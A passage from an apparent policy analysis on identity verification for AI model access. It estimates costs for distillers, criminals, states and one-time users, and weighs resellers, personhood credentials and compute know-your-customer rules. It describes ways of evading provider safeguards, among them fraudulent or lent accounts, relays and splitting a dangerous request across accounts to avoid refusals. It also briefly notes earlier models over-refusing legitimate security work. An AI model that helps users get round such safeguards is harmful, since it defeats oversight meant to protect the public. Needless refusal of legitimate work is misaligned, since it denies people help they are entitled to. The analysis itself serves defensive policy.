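Even so, the cost would probably not stop a large AI company. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June 2026. If every account had needed an identity check at the prices above, the accounts would have cost $1.25 million to $8.75 million, or 4 to 30 cents per exchange. By comparison, CNAS puts the cost of a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars.

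Finding enough people to lend their identities would have been harder. At one account per person, the operators would have needed more than 550 new lenders a day for 45 days, whereas one of the larger Idena operations took up to a year to pass 1,400 accounts. Brokers recruiting at the faster rate would run out of people willing to accept the lowest payments, and the price would rise. But this would hinder operators only if the provider checked every account and limited how many each person could open, and Anthropic checks only some accounts.

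A company that chooses its questions well may also need far fewer accounts. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. By another estimate, the worked examples DeepSeek used to train its R1 model contained only about 6.4 billion tokens. At the same number of tokens per exchange, that much text would take 256,000 to 683,000 exchanges. At 700 exchanges per account, that would require roughly 370 to 980 accounts, costing $18,000 to $340,000 in total.

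### Criminal groups and states

A small criminal group falls between the bulk user and the one-time user. Suppose it wants to keep ten accounts running for 90 days. At a 10% daily closure rate, it needs about 100 accounts, for $5,000 to $35,000, which a successful ransomware gang can easily afford. If the provider links the accounts and closes all ten whenever it detects one, the group needs about 600, for $30,000 to $209,000. That cost might push it towards stolen logins or models it can run itself.

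These prices are for ordinary accounts, and an approved security researcher would want much more. Someone who sees a 5% chance of losing a job and reputation worth $200,000 would need at least $10,000 to lend their account. A gang could pay that, but it would have more trouble finding a willing researcher without alerting the provider.

Neither the price nor the number of people needed is much of an obstacle for a state. A government can issue genuine passports in invented names, register companies, and order its employees to enrol. The provider is then relying on its adversary to confirm who is real. The provider can reject that government's documents, but North Korea got round the same obstacle by paying Americans. Identity checks can still delay a state and leave traces, and American prosecutors did find many of the people who helped the North Korean workers. Delays and traces are much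 more useful against a long campaign than against a single theft of knowledge.

### Would a terrorist use the same routes?

Qian argues that a terrorist could get help with a biological weapon through the same kind of methods Chinese developers use to reach blocked models. AI companies expect to trace requests to identifiable people and cut off those who misbehave. A relay makes both harder by hiding its users and quickly replacing closed accounts. Someone could also divide a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and spread them over several accounts, so that no single conversation reveals the project. If thousands of students and programmers can get access this way without special skill, a determined attacker can too.

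CNAS notes, however, that a relay can't hide the prompt, because the model needs it to answer. So a refusal works equally well whether a terrorist uses a rented account or their own. A relay's customer also has to trust an operator who may substitute a weaker model and may keep a copy of the conversation.

Qian is right about identity and account closure, but the argument doesn't show that relays let users evade refusals. It is strongest when the provider can't decide from the text of a request alone whether to answer. The provider must then either refuse everybody, which frustrates honest users, or rely on knowing who is asking. A lent account in a vetted-access programme would therefore be more dangerous than any number of ordinary accounts behind a relay. Users can also evade refusals by splitting up a question, but a terrorist could do this just as well with one honestly registered account.

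### Stronger tools for defenders

OpenAI would accept some of this risk to help defenders. Its security partners had complained that earlier models sometimes refused legitimate work, Axios reports. A company that treats every user alike has to set its safeguards for the worst user, which gives defenders a weaker tool than they could have had. Verification lets the company relax those safeguards for people it has reason to trust. It also means the company doesn't have to choose a few favoured partners. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, said that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

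Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often access leaks and how much damage a leak does. The 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, or about $2.55 billion, according to Uren. Nobody knows how often an approval would lead to an attack of that size that would not otherwise have happened. If one in 10,000 did, each approval would carry an expected cost of $255,000, and the average approved defender would have to prevent more damage than that. At one in a million, the expected cost would be only $2,550.

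Some of OpenAI's rules should keep the rate down. OpenAI tells approved organisations to reserve a separate workspace for internal security work and keep customer traffic out of it, so a relay's mixture of translation, homework and programming would stand out there. Approved customers still have some requests refused. Approval alone doesn't exempt them from OpenAI's record-keeping, so investigators will often have a log to examine.

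The argument works best for cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaws that attackers would exploit. It is weaker for biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to produce and distribute than a software patch, and a single leak could kill a great many people. A programme that makes sense for thousands of security researchers could therefore be reckless for work on dangerous viruses.

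### Going after the resellers

Feldman, writing with Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao, argues that Washington already has the tools to act against resellers. Resellers are easy to find because they need customers. CNAS reports that the leading reseller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms has completed more than 50,000 transactions. A seller like that has a reputation and a payment account to lose. Removing it would also leave buyers to deal with unknown sellers, more of whom might be swindlers. This is one of the few measures that could hinder one-time users as well as bulk users.

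CNAS says prosecutors could treat the use of fraudulent credentials as wire fraud or unauthorised access to a computer. It also says the Treasury could impose sanctions and warn banks about payments to relays, and the Commerce Department could put relay operators on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. But the department doesn't currently treat a model's answers as controlled exports, so a listing might not stop an American company from serving the relay. H.R. 8283, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April 2026, would have the government publicly identify those responsible and would authorise sanctions against them.

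In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Even a successful lawsuit is hard to enforce across so many countries, and operators can start again under another name. One large relay lists the cost of closed accounts among its ordinary expenses.

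Uren expects disruption to have little effect, because the trade is profitable and has many customers besides the companies copying models. Uren sees action against a named company as a more promising deterrent, since Alibaba, for example, has American investors and does business in the United States. But trade policy hinders such action. In June 2026 the administration held back from listing more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing.

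In 2013, Twitter suspended accounts that merchants were selling, and the cost of a working account rose about tenfold. Within two weeks the merchants had adapted, and the cost had fallen by more than half. Pursuing resellers of access to AI models will probably have a similar effect, keeping costs high only while the pressure lasts. A single round of lawsuits or sanctions would achieve little, but a steady campaign against the largest sellers could achieve a good deal against bulk users.

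### Who bears the cost of checking

An identity check requires every honest user to hand over documents and perhaps a face image, while a dangerous one-time user can expect to get round it for between $65 and $455. Some honest users can't comply because they have no documents, and *Personhood credentials* cites an estimate that 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity they can use online. Other honest users may stop asking an AI model about an illness, an abusive partner or a government they fear once their name is on the account.

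Checks can also harm people who never wanted the service. Qian warns that criminals could reuse faces collected for AI checks to open fraudulent bank accounts or invent employment records, and that the people pictured would face the legal consequences.

A provider can answer much of this objection by checking identity only where the check protects against something serious. People who want a model with fewer safeguards already have to explain their work, so showing a passport reveals little more about them. The same demand is much harder to justify for someone who wants help with a letter. Selective checks are therefore easier to justify than universal ones, though they are weaker against bulk users.

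### Limiting accounts without collecting names

*Personhood credentials* proposes a way to limit bulk use while collecting less personal data. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that an applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential from it. The applicant's device creates a public key and a matching private key, and the issuer adds the public key to a list. To open an account elsewhere, the person proves that they hold a private key that matches one on the list, without revealing which one. The proof also produces a code unique to that person and that service, so the service can count the person's accounts and keep out someone it has banned. Neither the issuer nor another service can use the code to track the person.

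The proposal favours several issuers over one, so that no single body controls who can go online, but this loosens the limit on accounts. If an AI company accepted credentials from three issuers and allowed one account per credential, each person could open three accounts, and the bulk user's 11,000 accounts would need about 3,700 people instead of 11,000. That would still be much stricter than phone codes, which a seller can supply without recruiting anybody.

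It would barely affect a one-time user. The paper argues, for example, that a con artist who hands an AI system a single verified dating profile does less damage than one who hands over many. That is true of dating fraud, spam and fake public comments, but the argument doesn't apply to harm that one account is enough to cause.

The privacy protections would also remove some of the benefits of an identity check. Investigators could not learn the lender's name from the credential, and two AI companies could not use it to discover that they shared a dangerous customer. To discourage lending, the proposal has credentials expire or has holders prove themselves again. Repeated proof is difficult to require without weakening privacy, so the proposal suggests that some issuers use short expiry dates instead, which would make a lender come back for each renewal. Personhood credentials therefore suit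 services where bulk abuse is the main concern, but are a poor replacement for vetting people who want dangerous capabilities.

### Checking the customers of computing providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checking people who train powerful models instead of people who use them. The scheme would cover customers who rent more than a set amount of computing power. Providers already bill for each chip by the hour, so they could work out how many calculations a customer has bought without looking at the customer's data. They would keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese customers because a provider can cut off a customer's cloud access at any time, which can't be done with a chip that has already been exported.

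Ordinary people who lend their identities would be of little use here. A nail salon employee can plausibly apply for a programming job but not rent enough chips to train a leading model. A shell company could plausibly rent them, and the experiments with company-formation firms suggest that one would not be hard to get. A customer could also spread the work over several providers to stay below the threshold at each, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate. The scheme doesn't cover the use of finished models, so it wouldn't affect a one-time user.

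Congress has since taken up part of the idea. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to controlled chips as well as their physical export. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports it but says that closing the remote-access gap also requires cloud companies to check their customers. The law firm Freshfields thought the bill had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

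How much the law covers will depend on its wording. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that the Senate version applies to companies that rent raw computing power but not to the same companies when they train on a managed platform. CNAS expects the law to let the government regulate access to models' answers too, which is hard to reconcile with the narrower Senate text. If the narrower reading is correct, the law could restrict someone who trains a model on rented chips without restricting relays.

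### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the main remedies by the strength of the evidence that they work, starting with the strongest.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Bulk user | One-time user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linking accounts | Purchases of Twitter accounts before and after mass suspensions | Large effect while it continues | Almost none |
| Repeat checks | Survey data on Chinese gaming limits; Idena and delivery apps | Large effect if each face can serve only one account | Small |
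| Limits on what any account can do | Banks' power to reverse transfers; filters on AI models | Moderate effect | Potentially large |
| Liability for lenders and organisations | One email experiment; court cases | Probably small | Depends on what the lender could lose |
| Hardware keys | Protection against theft, with no test against lending | Small | Small |

Linking accounts ranks highest because the Twitter purchases provide a direct measurement of its effect. AI companies have also found large groups of accounts through shared payment methods and timing. They could find more by combining what they know, since a customer can spread requests over several companies so that none sees the pattern. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes calculated from suspicious prompts, like the one technology companies use for terrorist content. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone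 alters one word, so the companies would need a kind that stays similar when the text does. Uncertainty about competition and privacy law has slowed this cooperation, and CNAS wants the government to clarify what companies may share.

The evidence for repeat checks is more mixed. Real-name checks at each login probably reduced gaming among Chinese high-school students, but operators on Idena paid people to keep taking the tests. Random selfie checks should hinder someone who runs hundreds of accounts far more than someone who needs one lender for three days. A provider could instead ask for a face check when someone first uses a sensitive capability, though nobody appears to have tested this. The check would require the lender to return at a moment that would matter in a later investigation.

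Limits on what any account can do have less direct evidence behind them, but they deserve more weight against a one-time user than anything higher in the table. An AI provider can't take back an answer the way a bank can reverse a transfer, so it has to act before it answers, by refusing, by requiring a second approved person, or by confining the strongest tools to approved networks or supervised rooms. None of these measures depends on detecting people who lend out their accounts, but they can fail in other ways, as Fable's safeguards did when Amazon's researchers got round them. Strict limits also slow down honest researchers.

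The evidence that liability works is weak. The emails to American company-formation firms suggest that organisations respond somewhat to a credible threat of enforcement. Individual lenders mostly seem to underestimate their risk or to have little that a court can take. A provider could probably achieve more by holding an organisation responsible for its users. If a whole security team can lose its access because one employee lent out an account, colleagues and managers have a reason to prevent lending, and they know far more than the provider about who is doing the work.

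Hardware keys rank last only as a way to prevent lending, since they do protect against theft. *Personhood credentials* adds that these devices are not scarce enough to show that two users are different people.

### When open-weight models catch up

All these controls depend on people having to use a model through its provider. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without a provider checking their identity, reading their requests or closing their account. If open-weight models match a restricted model's dangerous abilities eight months after its release, identity checks on that model can provide at most eight months of protection.

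Those months could still be valuable if defenders use them to repair software or prepare countermeasures. This strengthens OpenAI's case for giving defenders early access, because defenders who spend most of that period waiting for approval have little time left for this work.

Bulk users affect how long the period lasts. CNAS argues that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the abilities of an American model, others can freely copy them from the developer's own models. The copies may lack the original's safeguards. If distillation shortened the period from eight months to six, a person with one dangerous question could get an answer two months earlier without renting an account. Closing bulk users' accounts may therefore hinder one-time users more than the cost model predicts, because it delays the day when one-time users no longer need an account.

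Identity checks don't affect the other ways companies can catch up. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes American firms' training data reaching Chinese laboratories through ordinary sales. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments have both signalled plans to curb open-weight models, and that China is considering export restrictions. Such rules could delay the next open model, but they can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

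### Predictions that could prove wrong

Ordinary accounts that have passed an identity check at the largest AI companies will probably stay on sale for less than $500 until at least the end of 2027. If repeated test purchases show that a working account costs more than $1,000 for six months in a row, then either people willing to lend their identities are scarcer or detection is better than the evidence from other markets suggests.

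If a provider starts asking for selfies at random times, sellers should move from selling accounts outright to renting them by the week or month, with the lender available to take the selfies. This prediction is wrong if sellers keep selling accounts outright and those accounts survive the new checks, or if the trade disappears.

A single wave of account closures should reduce the share of purchased accounts that work without changing asking prices much, and most of the effect should fade within about two months. If the share stays low for longer without further action by the provider, Uren is too pessimistic about disruption. A new criminal offence for lenders should have even less effect on its own. If a country creates one and the price of accounts in names from that country rises by more than a fifth over the next year, compared with prices elsewhere, penalties deter lenders more than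 the court cases suggest.

The first well-documented case of someone lending vetted access will more likely involve an employee or contractor of an approved organisation helping someone they know than a person recruited by a broker. Relays are unlikely to sell a vetted model openly before an open-weight model matches it. A confirmed purchase of such access from a public price list would show that approved accounts are easier to get, or easier to replace, than one would expect given how few there are.

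The most important prediction is that vetted access is much harder to obtain than an ordinary verified account. A provider could test this by giving 20 independent teams $1,000 and two weeks each, and asking ten to obtain an ordinary account and ten to obtain vetted access. The teams would have the provider's permission and would not use the model for anything harmful. Most of the teams seeking ordinary accounts should succeed, and at most one or two of those seeking vetted access. If vetted access proves as easy to obtain as an ordinary account, keeping the vetted group small offers no real protection, and the provider should not rely on identity to decide who gets a more dangerous model.
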